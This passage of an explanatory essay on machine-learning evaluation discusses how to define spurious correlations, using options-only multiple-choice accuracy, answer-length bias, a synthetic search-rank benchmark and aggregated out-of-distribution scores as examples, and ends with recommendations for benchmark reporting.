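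A rule can match the true average effect of negating the verb and still misclassify sentences, because opposite effects can cancel. In the balanced mix, half of the sentences would be negative whether every verb were negated or plain, so the true average effect is zero. The third rule ignores the verb, so its average effect is also zero, but it misclassifies half of the sentences.

The evaluator therefore has to compare the two effects sentence by sentence. Changing "was disappointing" to "wasn't disappointing" changes the correct answer from negative to positive, but the second rule gives "negative" both times. Adding "and green is not red" to a hypothesis leaves the correct answer the same, so a model that changes its answer has given the negation too much weight.

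## Multiple-choice options and search rank as clues to the answer

Language models can answer many multiple-choice questions without seeing the question, much as classifiers can label many SNLI pairs without seeing the premise. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the answer options, with a few solved examples in the same format. The questions came from ARC (school science), MMLU (57 subjects, such as history and law) and HellaSwag (choosing how a described scene continues). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the letter that was most often correct. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where its accuracy was 58.5%.

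*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) reports a similar experiment on 12 newer models. It compares immediate answers with answers given after step-by-step reasoning, using 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level benchmark SuperGPQA. Given only the options, all the models scored well above the roughly 25% expected from random guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The table gives results for four of the other models, in percent.

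| Model, given only the options | ARC, immediate | ARC, with reasoning | MMLU, immediate | MMLU, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |

Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations when models had only the options, and in 25 when they also had the question. Without the question, longer reasoning hardly helped GPT-5 Mini. Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option reduced its ARC accuracy from 52.9% to 48.5%, so it still answered most of the time.

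A model trained to pick the right answer from the options alone can find more clues in them than a prompted model can. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 83% accuracy for a small model trained this way on a version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A trained classifier better measures how much the options reveal about the answer, while a prompted model shows how much an ordinary model detects without such training.

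### How the models found the answers

One possible explanation is that the models had seen the test questions in training. The 2024 experiments tested this with prompts that only a model that remembered the question could answer. For example, one prompt printed the correct answer beside all four letters and asked which letter was right. The models did little or no better than they would have by always choosing the most common letter. This is good evidence against exact memorisation in those four models, but the test could miss a model that had seen the options in a different order.

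The researchers then asked the models to judge each option separately as true or false. They converted the judgements into a score comparable with a four-way choice. For example, a model that accepted two options, one of them correct, got 50%. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they were probably comparing the options. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better when judging options separately. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a single option's style may be enough to reveal whether it is correct.

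In a third test, each model guessed the missing question and then answered its own guess, scoring about as well on ARC and MMLU as it had from the options alone. Replacing the guess with an unrelated question from the benchmark lowered the score in 11 of 12 cases, so the guesses contained useful information. In 43 cases where Llama 2 answered correctly and its guessed question made sense, 42% of the guesses had the same meaning as the original question.

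Balepur and colleagues read 180 of the reasoning texts that three newer models produced on ARC. Some relied on superficial cues, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false options, looked for patterns or guessed what the question was. When a model guessed a question and answered correctly, the guess matched the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it answered incorrectly.

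A reasoning text may not describe how the model chose its answer, so the researchers checked this in several ways. GPT-5 could predict a model's answer from its text more than 90% of the time, and when the researchers planted oddities such as a duplicated option, the models either mentioned them or changed their answers. These checks make the texts useful evidence, but a model could still write a sensible explanation for a choice it made on other grounds. The researchers also could not rule out that the newer models had seen some questions before, which would make their answers easier to guess.

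Options-only accuracy therefore doesn't measure how many questions are faulty. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, has three models answer without the question and also examines how they reach correct answers. Models given the full question did slightly worse on the items it flagged as containing shortcuts. They did much better on the items that models could answer from the options by any means, perhaps because many of those items were easy. An evaluator who deleted every item that models could answer from the options would remove sound questions along with faulty ones.

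### A longer option

A formal clue is a feature of how an option is written, such as its length. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) intervenes on length by having GPT-4o lengthen one option without adding helpful information. In a question about the capital of France, for example, "Paris" becomes "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". Lengthening any option this way leaves the correct answer unchanged, so length is spurious under the causal definition wherever it correlates with correctness.

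Suppose a publisher's writers qualify their correct answers carefully, so that the longest of the four options is right in 50% of questions. If this is equally true of all the publisher's tests, length is not spurious under the invariance definition relative to those tests. Adding a test whose editor made the options equally long on average would make length spurious under that definition. Under the target-distribution definition, length is not spurious for a model that takes another of the publisher's tests and knows nothing else, because choosing the longest option is wrong 50% of the time and guessing is wrong 75% of the time. On the edited test, a model that also knew the subject would do better to ignore length.

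The length of an answer option can influence a model even when the model has all the information it needs. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures, and concluded that when the options differ subtly, their length often influences the answer more than the picture does. In one experiment, the right answers to 200 questions were short and some wrong answers were long. The researchers decoded a model's internal state at each layer as if the model were about to answer. A preference for the long wrong option appeared in the middle layers, well before the final answer. This suggests that the bias is part of how the model weighs the options, although the layer-by-layer result comes from a single small model.

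### Guessing the missing question

Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium but not the question, one model in the 2025 study guessed that the question was "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" and chose trees. The cue is a pattern across the options, only one of which is renewable. The writer's question is a common cause of this pattern and the right answer, because it also determines which wrong options are suitable.

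The causal verdict depends on the label. Replacing "coal" with "wind" would break the pattern, but "trees" would still be a correct answer. The pattern is therefore spurious if the label is whether "trees" is a correct answer, but not if the label is whether it is the only correct answer, because "wind" would also be correct.

The pattern is stable across tests whose writers choose wrong options that lack the property in question. It would fail in a test that reused the same list for "Which of these is a metal?" The 2024 paper recommends this kind of design, pairing similar questions that share their options but have different answers. No method that uses only the options can average more than 50% on such pairs, whether it relies on length, style or a guessed question. A model given both questions doesn't need to guess them, so under the target-distribution definition the pattern is spurious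 on the paired test if it overrides the printed question in the model's answers.

This route can be hard to distinguish from a formal clue. Another ARC question asked which object could best demonstrate an exothermic (heat-releasing) reaction. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose a car engine, because the other options (a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle) seemed to belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle instead. As with the trees, the model looked for the odd one out, but here this did not lead it to the tested distinction.

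### Rejecting a false option

Other reasoning texts rejected food chains in which spiders ate grass or rabbits ate mice. If the question asks for a correct food chain, rejecting these options uses the biology it is meant to test. Correcting a false chain could also make that option the right answer, so an option's falsehood is not a spurious cue under the causal definition.

A false statement is a wrong answer to "Which of these is true?" but the right answer to "Which of these is false?", so the relation between falsehood and the label depends on the question. Under the invariance definition, falsehood by itself is spurious relative to a set of tests that mix the two kinds of question in different proportions. The statement and the question taken together are not spurious, just as the verb and adjective together were stable in Eisenstein's grammar. Under the target-distribution definition,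 falsehood is not spurious on a test that always asks for the true statement, since rejecting false options can only help there.

### The same score from different abilities

In an invented example, two models each use subject knowledge to answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly. On the other 40, the first model chooses the longest option, which is right half the time. The second uses subject knowledge to rule out two false options and guesses between the remaining two, so it is also right half the time, and both models score 80%.

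| Test | Model that uses length | Model that rejects false options |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 80% | 80% |
| Length made uninformative | 70% | 80% |
| Same questions without options | 60% | 60% |

The two models' scores differ when option length is made uninformative, but not when the options are removed. If the score is meant to measure how often a model can answer users who give no options, 80% is 20 points too high for both. If it is meant to measure knowledge of the subject, at least some of the second model's extra points are valid, because it recognized 80 wrong options as false. If the test is meant only to predict scores on the publisher's next test, the first model's 80% is accurate too.

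None of the three definitions determines which of these purposes is the right one. Length is spurious under the causal definition for all of them, even though it makes the forecast of the next score more accurate. For the other two, the benchmark's purpose determines which tests and which deployment are relevant. Even then, deciding whether a cue is spurious does not settle whether using it is part of the ability being measured. The benchmark's designers might want to exclude skill at working with partial knowledge, or to measure it, as is done in many school exams.

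### Search rank in Syn-Ledger

The same problem arises when a model has to find information for itself. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as search, and its harness is the program that controls what it stores, searches and reads. Developers now have coding agents rewrite a harness repeatedly to raise its benchmark score. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bad Genius* that such a harness can come to depend on patterns shared across the whole benchmark. Testing on new tasks from the same benchmark won't expose this, because they share those patterns.

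Syn-Ledger is a set of 320 arithmetic tasks built to measure the effect. Each task has 12 documents of accounting records. Two contain the amounts needed for the answer, and the other ten contain similar records for the wrong company, period or version. Five features of a document can be favourable or unfavourable: its search rank, its file name, its folder depth, its format, and whether the important records come first. Search rank is favourable when the document appears early in the results of a broad query.

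In the balanced version, each task has two evidence documents, one with the favourable level of any given feature and one with the unfavourable level. The ten other documents are split five and five. No feature or combination of features helps to identify the evidence. In the other version, both evidence documents have the favourable level of a given feature in 24 of every 32 tasks, and the remaining eight tasks have one of each. The ten other documents are the same in both versions.

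Across 32 tasks in the unbalanced version, 56 of the 64 evidence documents rank early, as do 160 of the 320 others. An early document therefore has a 26% chance of containing evidence (56/216), and a late one has a 5% chance (8/168). In the balanced version, both probabilities are 17%. The five features are much more informative together. At least 24 evidence documents have favourable values for all five, compared with only ten of the others, so a document with all five favourable contains evidence at least 70% of the time.

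Zhu and colleagues tested several harnesses on 208 held-out tasks, all using GPT-5.6 Sol. HarnessEvolve is an existing method for improving harnesses. Their own method, CHASE, adds a second agent to look for changes in presentation that would eliminate a new harness's gains, and rejects harnesses that lose too much. They also ran a method that chose its harness by its score on balanced tasks.

| Harness | Accuracy, unbalanced version | Accuracy, balanced version |
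|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 81.9% | 15.2% |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6% | 18.3% |
| Chosen on balanced tasks | 83.0% | 32.7% |
| CHASE | 87.2% | 38.3% |

On the unbalanced version, HarnessEvolve gained 11.7 percentage points over the starting harness and CHASE gained 5.3. On the balanced version, where the features are uninformative, HarnessEvolve gained only 3.0 points, which could be due to chance, while CHASE gained 23.1. An evaluator who saw only the unbalanced scores would choose HarnessEvolve, although CHASE is about 20 points better on the balanced version.

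The fall in the starting harness's accuracy is harder to interpret, because the balanced version removes the clues but also makes the evidence harder to reach. An agent can open documents only six times per task, and each opening shows three of a document's six records. In the balanced version, one evidence document always has its important records in the second half, so the agent needs at least three openings. In the unbalanced version, two are enough in three-quarters of the tasks. The balanced version also always places one evidence document late in the search results, which show only four documents unless the agent asks for more.

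Zhu and colleagues compare gains over the starting harness so that equal losses cancel out. But a harness that had learned to request more results and read documents to the end would lose less than others, so CHASE's advantage could partly reflect more thorough searching. The experiment also changes all five features together, so it can't show how much any harness relied on rank.

The effect may be much smaller in benchmarks not designed around such clues. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents, changing the format of the search results lowered the starting harness's accuracy only from 68.0% to 64.5%. That change did not alter the order of the results, so the drop does not estimate the effect of rank.

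### When a high rank is good evidence

In the unbalanced version of Syn-Ledger, search rank is spurious under the causal definition because moving a document up the results does not add the missing amounts to it. Rank is also spurious under the invariance definition across the two versions, because an early document contains evidence 26% of the time in one and 17% in the other. Comparing tasks within the unbalanced version would not reveal this, since the proportion is the same across them by design. For an agent choosing its first document with no other information, rank is not spurious under the target-distribution definition in either version, because using it improves the choice in one and makes no difference in the other.

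A program assigned Syn-Ledger's ranks to create a clue, whereas an ordinary search engine tries to put relevant pages first. Suppose exactly one of an engine's ten results contains the answer, and that result comes first in 60% of searches. An agent that can open only one page, and can't judge the pages by their titles, succeeds 60% of the time if it opens the first and 10% of the time if it chooses at random. Rank is still spurious under the causal definition, but it is good evidence, like the medical test. If the engine started selling the first place to advertisers and the first page then had the answer only 5% of the time, rank would be spurious under the target-distribution definition as well.

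Zhu and colleagues recognise that the verdict depends on the setting. They count the order of search results among features a task does not require, but they also say that a drop in score shows a shortcut only once someone has specified what the deployment guarantees. In their example, a harness may rely on a named field in a tool's output if the tool's provider promises to keep it. A provider could similarly promise to return search results in order of relevance.

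If Syn-Ledger's score is meant to measure whether an agent can recognise the right records by their contents, starting with the highest-ranked documents is a shortcut, and the balanced version is the better test, except that it requires agents to open more documents. If the score is meant to measure whether an agent can answer questions using a working search engine while opening a limited number of documents, starting at the top is part of the skill. The balanced version would then penalise agents for a habit that helps them in practice, and an agent that ignored rank would deserve a lower score.

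## Which definition an evaluator should use

An agent that starts with the top search result may be showing a skill or taking a shortcut, depending on what the evaluator wants its score to measure. Researchers often don't specify this. Bell and Wang sorted 287 machine-learning papers by their reasons for objecting to a correlation, and some papers gave several. In 44% of the papers the objection was that the correlation would not hold in new data, in 36% that it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% that relying on it would cause harm, and in 18% that a person would not use it. Only 4% used a causal definition.

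An evaluator can't call a cue irrelevant without first describing the task, or predict that it will fail in new data without saying which data. Bell and Wang found that authors rarely name the distributions they have in mind. Without a list of distributions, the objection that a cue will fail applies to every correlation, because every correlation fails in some possible distribution.

### Two models and a break-even point

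Suppose a benchmark has yes-or-no questions about documents. A document's length predicts the correct answer to 90% of the questions, although changing the length would not change the answer. One model uses the content and is right 80% of the time in every setting. Another uses only the length, so it is right 90% of the time on the benchmark and in any deployment like it, 50% of the time where length is uninformative, and 10% of the time where the relation is reversed.

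If a share p of the cases in a deployment have an uninformative cue and the rest resemble the benchmark, the cue model's accuracy is

0.9(1 − p) + 0.5p = 0.9 − 0.4p.

The cue model's accuracy is below the content model's 80% when the share p of cases with an uninformative cue is more than a quarter. If the cue is reversed in a further share q of cases, the content model is better whenever p + 2q is more than a quarter, because one reversed case lowers the cue model's accuracy as much as two uninformative ones.

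| Deployment | Content model | Cue model |
|---|---|---|
| Like the benchmark | 80% | 90% |
| Cue uninformative in 10% of cases | 80% | 86% |
| Cue uninformative in 25% of cases | 80% | 80% |
| Cue uninformative in 40% of cases | 80% | 74% |
| Cue reversed in 20% of cases | 80% | 74% |

A developer who doesn't know p can use its average. If p is equally likely to be 10% or 60%, the cue model's expected accuracy is 76%. The content model is then the better choice, even though the cue model has an even chance of doing better.

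The break-even point matters only to a developer who has to use one model for all cases. A developer who could tell which cases had an informative cue could use the cue model for those and the content model for the rest. If p is a quarter, this would give 87.5%.

### The case for intervention tests

The causal definition suits an evaluator who wants to know what a score says about a model's ability. The argument has three premises:

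1. A score is evidence of an ability only to the extent that the model used that ability to get its right answers.
2. If changing a cue would leave the right answer the same, following the cue is not part of the ability to find that answer.
3. If a model's answers change when an evaluator changes only that cue, the model is following it.

Part of such a model's score is therefore not evidence of the ability, wherever people use the model. In the example, if an evaluator lengthened or shortened the documents at random, the cue model's accuracy would fall to 50% and the content model's would stay at 80%. The evaluator can learn this without knowing p.

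Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a formal version of the test. Let Z be something that should not affect the answer, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had been z. A model f passes if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

The evaluator still has to decide what belongs in Z, which Veitch and colleagues call "a problem-specific judgement". In an experiment on natural language inference, they made the debatable choice to let Z stand for whether the writer intended to use negation. They measured accuracy on each combination of label and negation, which is a reasonable check. But an evaluator who applied the formula literally, by inserting "not" into hypotheses and requiring the same answers, would penalise models for reading correctly.

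The main objection to the formal test is that a model can fail it by using information that is reliable everywhere. Veitch and colleagues discuss product reviews, where the label is whether readers find a review helpful and Z is the reviewer's sentiment. Enthusiastic people may write more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. Suppose 80% of enthusiastic reviewers and 30% of the others write in detail, and readers find 70% of detailed reviews and 30% of short ones helpful, whoever wrote them. A model that relies on detail is then right 70% of the time on any website, whatever share of its reviewers is enthusiastic. But it fails the test, because a different level of enthusiasm could have changed how much detail the reviewer wrote. If the text contains no other useful information, a model that passes must give every review the same answer. When half of the reviewers are enthusiastic, that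 model is right at most 52% of the time.

An evaluator can avoid this problem by editing the finished review instead of imagining a different reviewer. Replacing "great" with "awful" leaves the amount of detail unchanged, so the model that relies on detail passes the test. But the evaluator must also decide what to hold fixed, which is the same choice as the one between total and direct effects.

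A model can also pass an intervention test by ignoring its input. When Veitch and colleagues trained a model too strongly for invariance, it gave every pair of sentences the same label. The test therefore has to include questions whose right answer changes, or at least measure accuracy.

Passing does have some value as a forecast. In another experiment, Veitch and colleagues trained models to predict helpfulness from Amazon clothing reviews. The label matched the review's sentiment in 30% of training examples, and they varied this rate in the test data. An ordinary model did worse than chance when the rate was 80%. Models trained to depend less on sentiment lost less accuracy as the rate changed, but were slightly less accurate at the original rate. However, the researchers designed the shift to affect the one cue these models were trained to depend on less, and a real deployment may differ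 in other ways.

Evaluators who can't edit the inputs have to look for statistical signs of invariance instead. Veitch and colleagues show that the right sign depends on the direction of causation. If the label causes the text, an invariant model's predictions are independent of the cue Z among examples with the same label. If the text causes the label and a hidden common cause links the label to Z, the predictions are independent of Z overall. In data where the label caused the text, training for overall independence made models more sensitive to edits. So an evaluator needs a causal judgement to choose between these tests, and passing either one doesn't prove that a model's predictions would stay the same if the inputs were edited.

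### The case for varied environments

A developer who calls a model robust is claiming that it will work in environments where nobody has tested it. The invariance definition suits this claim if we accept that a relation that has held in many different environments is more likely to hold in the next one than a relation that has already broken. The evaluator should then look for cues whose relation to the label varies across environments like those the claim covers. This doesn't require editing documents or knowing what causes the label.

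The argument depends on the environments differing in the right way. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested this for models that answer a question by selecting a phrase from a passage. They ranked five popular models trained on the SQuAD dataset, along with several of their own, by accuracy on each of five other datasets. They also ranked the models by how little they relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. They measured reliance by comparing a model's accuracy on SQuAD questions that a shortcut could solve with its accuracy on questions that the shortcut could not.

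The table gives the agreement between the two rankings. A value of 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation.

| Dataset used to rank models by accuracy | Agreement with ranking by shortcut reliance |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (the training source) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Two of the five new datasets were therefore much worse guides to shortcut reliance than the ordinary SQuAD test. SQuAD's 0.70 may be partly due to the researchers also using SQuAD questions to measure reliance. Even so, a developer who chose a model by NaturalQuestions accuracy would have learned almost nothing about these shortcuts. A dataset's top model can also be a poor choice when the overall agreement is good. Choosing by NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could give a model that relied on shortcuts 23% more than the best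 one.

One reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues trained models on each of the other datasets and found that these models also relied on SQuAD's shortcuts. Sharing can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was the best dataset for exposing these shortcuts even though a model trained on it relied on them about five times as much as one trained on SQuAD. The researchers suspect that unusual formatting made SearchQA and NaturalQuestions poor tests. They examined only shortcuts that other researchers had already found, so even the higher figures don't cover unknown ones.

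Adding a source in which length is uninformative would show that the cue model relies on length, just as a third source would have shown the reliance on colour in the digit images. But to choose that source, an evaluator must already know that length is the cue to test. The definition then loses much of its advantage over an intervention test, since an evaluator who knows the cue can often change it directly.

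### The case for a named deployment

The argument for the target-distribution definition is that people consult a benchmark to decide whether to use a model in a particular setting. That decision depends on how well the model will do there compared with the alternatives, so a cue that improves its performance there is not a fault. Nastl and Hardt's results on 16 tasks support this definition, because developers who discarded every cue except the clear causes would have gained no accuracy in any of the new environments.

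Its weakness is that deployments change. Suppose length is uninformative in 10% of a firm's cases this year, and that share rises by five percentage points each year. The cue model's accuracy starts at 86% and falls to the content model's level after three years. The firm can repeat the test, but labelling is expensive. If the cue model's accuracy had fallen to 76%, the firm would need about 860 labelled cases for the gap between the models to be twice its standard error.

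The firm doesn't always need an exact forecast of p. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends asking whether the same action is justified under every possibility the evidence leaves open. If the firm is confident that p will stay between 10% and 20%, the cue model is more accurate across the whole range. If the range is 10% to 40%, neither model is more accurate across the whole range, and the firm should collect more data or accept the lower but steady accuracy of the content model.

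General-purpose models are harder to evaluate because a developer may sell the same model to hospitals, schools and law firms. The model's average accuracy depends on the weight given to each use. If 90% of use resembles the benchmark, 5% has an uninformative cue and 5% has a reversed one, the cue model averages 84% and scores higher than the content model. With equal weights it averages 50%. The developer can publish the weights, but a customer whose documents all have a reversed cue will get 10% accuracy whatever the weights. Running their own tests is the right solution for customers, but it means the developer cannot report a single verdict for all of them.

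Evidence from deployments is also scarce. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the articles compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

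### Averages that hide a reversal

A test in a new environment usually produces one average, whether the evaluator wants to check robustness or forecast performance. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for failures behind such averages. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each of six datasets. Models that did better in the training environments usually also did better in the new one. Other researchers had taken this pattern as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare.

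They then wrote a program to search each test set for examples on which the pattern reversed and models with higher accuracy in the training environments had lower accuracy. The table gives the largest selections with a correlation below −0.3. One of the datasets has two test hospitals.

| Test set | Share of examples in the largest selection |
|---|---|
| Sketches of objects | 6% |
| Wildlife cameras | 25% |
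| Tumour slides, one hospital | 25% |
| Everyday photographs | 30% |
| Tumour slides, another hospital | 40% |
| Online comments | 50% |
| Chest X-rays | 75% |

Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. The table supports a weaker claim. The percentages are the sizes of subsets that a program selected to find a reversal, not failure rates. A negative correlation across thousands of models also doesn't mean that the best model on average is the worst on those subsets.

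Two models can rank differently on a selected subset than on the full set, even when the gap on the subset is small. Suppose 75 of 100 X-rays are selected. The first model classifies 60 of the 75 correctly and all of the other 25. The second classifies 63 of the 75 correctly and 10 of the other 25. The first model is less accurate on the selected X-rays (80% against 84%) but more accurate overall (85% against 73%), so a hospital that treats all 100 patients should prefer it.

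The reversals are not just a product of the search, however. Salaudeen and colleagues selected examples using some models and checked the result on others. The reversal remained, though weaker, when the two groups of models had different architectures. Randomly selected examples kept the original positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero. Something about the examples the search selected therefore makes models that are better overall do worse on them.

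A spurious cue is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate one. A new hospital that consistently labelled certain conditions differently could produce the same pattern, because models that had learned the original labels best would appear to make the most mistakes there. Random labelling errors would not have this effect. The researchers had detailed patient records only for the X-rays, where models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest. They also tried having other models describe the selected photographs, but the results were unreliable. In the published abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues claim only that the positive pattern "can be" a product of averaging, while in another version they write "is often".

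Salaudeen and colleagues also consider the view that a correlation is not spurious if it holds on average in the new environment, and reply that it can still harm a subset. Under the target-distribution definition, both positions can be right because they describe different deployments. A cue may help across a whole hospital but be spurious in a clinic that sees only patients with one condition. The evaluator therefore has to state which cases the average covers, as with the pooled and within-hospital scores for pneumonia.

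### Matching the definition to the claim

The three arguments support different claims about a model, so an evaluator could choose the definition that fits the claim they want to make. The next table applies this proposal to the cue model.

| Claim about the cue model | Evidence the claim needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It will be right 90% of the time at a named firm this year | Recent labelled cases from that firm | True if the firm's cases resemble the benchmark |
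| It will be right at least 80% of the time at each of ten named firms | A separate score for every firm | False if length is uninformative in more than a quarter of any firm's cases |
| It answers by reading the documents | Edits to length alone and to content alone | False everywhere |

The verdicts on the same cue differ without contradicting each other, because each one answers a different question. The proposal also explains why a model can use moonlight to forecast tides well without showing that it understands them.

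*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends a similar approach for regulators, a "Validity Case" that gives the evidence for each important claim separately, so that averaging cannot hide weak evidence for one claim behind strong evidence for another. The claims include unwritten ones implied by a product's interface or an organisation's decisions.

Without that detail, developers could evade the proposal. A company whose model fails an intervention test could withdraw the claim that the model reads documents, keep the forecast of 90%, and still call the product a document reader. The evaluator therefore has to judge what a reasonable customer would understand from the name. The company could also run all three tests and then choose a claim whose test the model passed. Setting the standard of evidence before testing, as the paper recommends where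 possible, would prevent this.

Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined the ability they were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured that ability. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 articles that two people read. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The results still suggest that for many benchmarks an evaluator would have to work out the claim before choosing a definition of spurious correlation.

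### Claims that need two tests

Testing a claim of robustness often requires an intervention as well as a range of environments. If length predicts the right answer 90% of the time at all ten firms, the cue model scores 90% at each one and passes. That verdict is correct if the developer claims robustness only for those firms. If the claim also covers other firms, editing the documents is the quickest way to find out what the model's accuracy depends on.

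When people will act on a model's forecasts, the evaluator also needs a trial of the model in use. In the pneumonia example, past records can't show what happens when the model changes the care patients receive.

A claim can also combine two of the three types. A law firm might want to know that a model reads contracts and will therefore save its lawyers time. Suppose an intervention test on court judgments shows that the model reads their content, and a trial at the firm shows that lawyers who use it finish sooner. The lawyers might have saved time by using its summaries while correcting its mistakes about the contracts, so the two results don't show that it reads contracts. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues more generally that good evidence for each step from a benchmark to a practical claim does not guarantee that the steps connect. He proposes recording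 what each step carries over to the next and the evidence for it. In this case, the missing evidence would come from an intervention test on the firm's own contracts.

Testing can't settle some disputes, such as whether an exam should reward a model for ruling out false options. A harder case is Bell and Wang's example of an image generator that may return mostly men when asked for a chief executive. This matches both the training data and who currently holds the top jobs at large companies. Someone can object to the pictures without claiming that the model is inaccurate or the correlation unstable. The objection is about which world the pictures should represent, and none of the three definitions addresses that.

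Other complaints about harm do fit the proposal. Online abuse often targets minority groups, so mentions of those groups can be a stable and accurate predictor of abuse. A filter that relies on them may do well on average but delete harmless posts by members of those groups. The relevant claim is that the filter treats harmless posts alike, and the evaluator can test it by comparing error rates on harmless posts that mention a group with error rates on those that don't.

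The proposal also has trouble with general-purpose models whose training data are unknown, because it is hard to check whether a model is robust to new environments without knowing which environments are new to it. Salaudeen and colleagues tested models that link images and text, without training them on the datasets. On the selected examples, the correlations were positive, ranging from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness, because the models might have seen both the original and the new environments in training, or neither.

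### What a benchmark report should state

A reader can check a verdict about shortcuts only if the evaluator publishes the decisions behind it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed 52 studies that recommend evaluation practices and found that the recommendations focus more on communication and reporting than on how to carry out a test. The SQuAD experiment shows the limit of that emphasis. Full disclosure would have let readers see which test the evaluator had chosen, but it would not have made NaturalQuestions a good test of shortcut reliance.

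The most useful thing to publish is the result for each question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that overall scores are not enough evidence for the conclusions people draw from them. In the example with documents, suppose the benchmark has 1,000 questions. The cue model correctly answers all 900 questions on which length points to the right answer and none of the other 100. The content model correctly answers about 720 of the 900 and 80 of the 100. Anyone with the individual results and the documents could find this pattern without running either model again. With real models the gap would be smaller, and a reader would also have to ask whether the 100 questions were harder for some other reason.

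Evaluators should also report how uncertain their results are. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review did so in any form. With the following entries, a reader could check the claim that the cue model answers by reading.

| What to state | Entry for the cue model |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model answers by reading the document |
| Label | The answer the document supports, not the answer key where the two differ |
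| Cue | Length, measured in words |
| Definition | Causal, because the claim is about how the model reaches its answers |
| Test | 500 documents, lengthened or shortened at random, with a person checking that each answer stayed the same |
| Side effects of the test | Longer documents may be harder to search, so the content model took the same test |
| Result | Cue model: 90% before the edits and 50% after, with a margin of about 4 points. Content model: 80% both times |
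| Subsets | Separate scores for questions on which length pointed to the right and wrong answers |
| Date and version | When the test took place and which version of the model it used |
| Not tested | Other cues, such as formatting and the position of the answer |

For a forecast, the evaluator would replace the test's entry with the deployment's name, the dates of the labelled cases and the share of those cases in which length was uninformative. A customer could then compare that share with the share in its own documents and see whether its own share was above or below the 25% break-even point.
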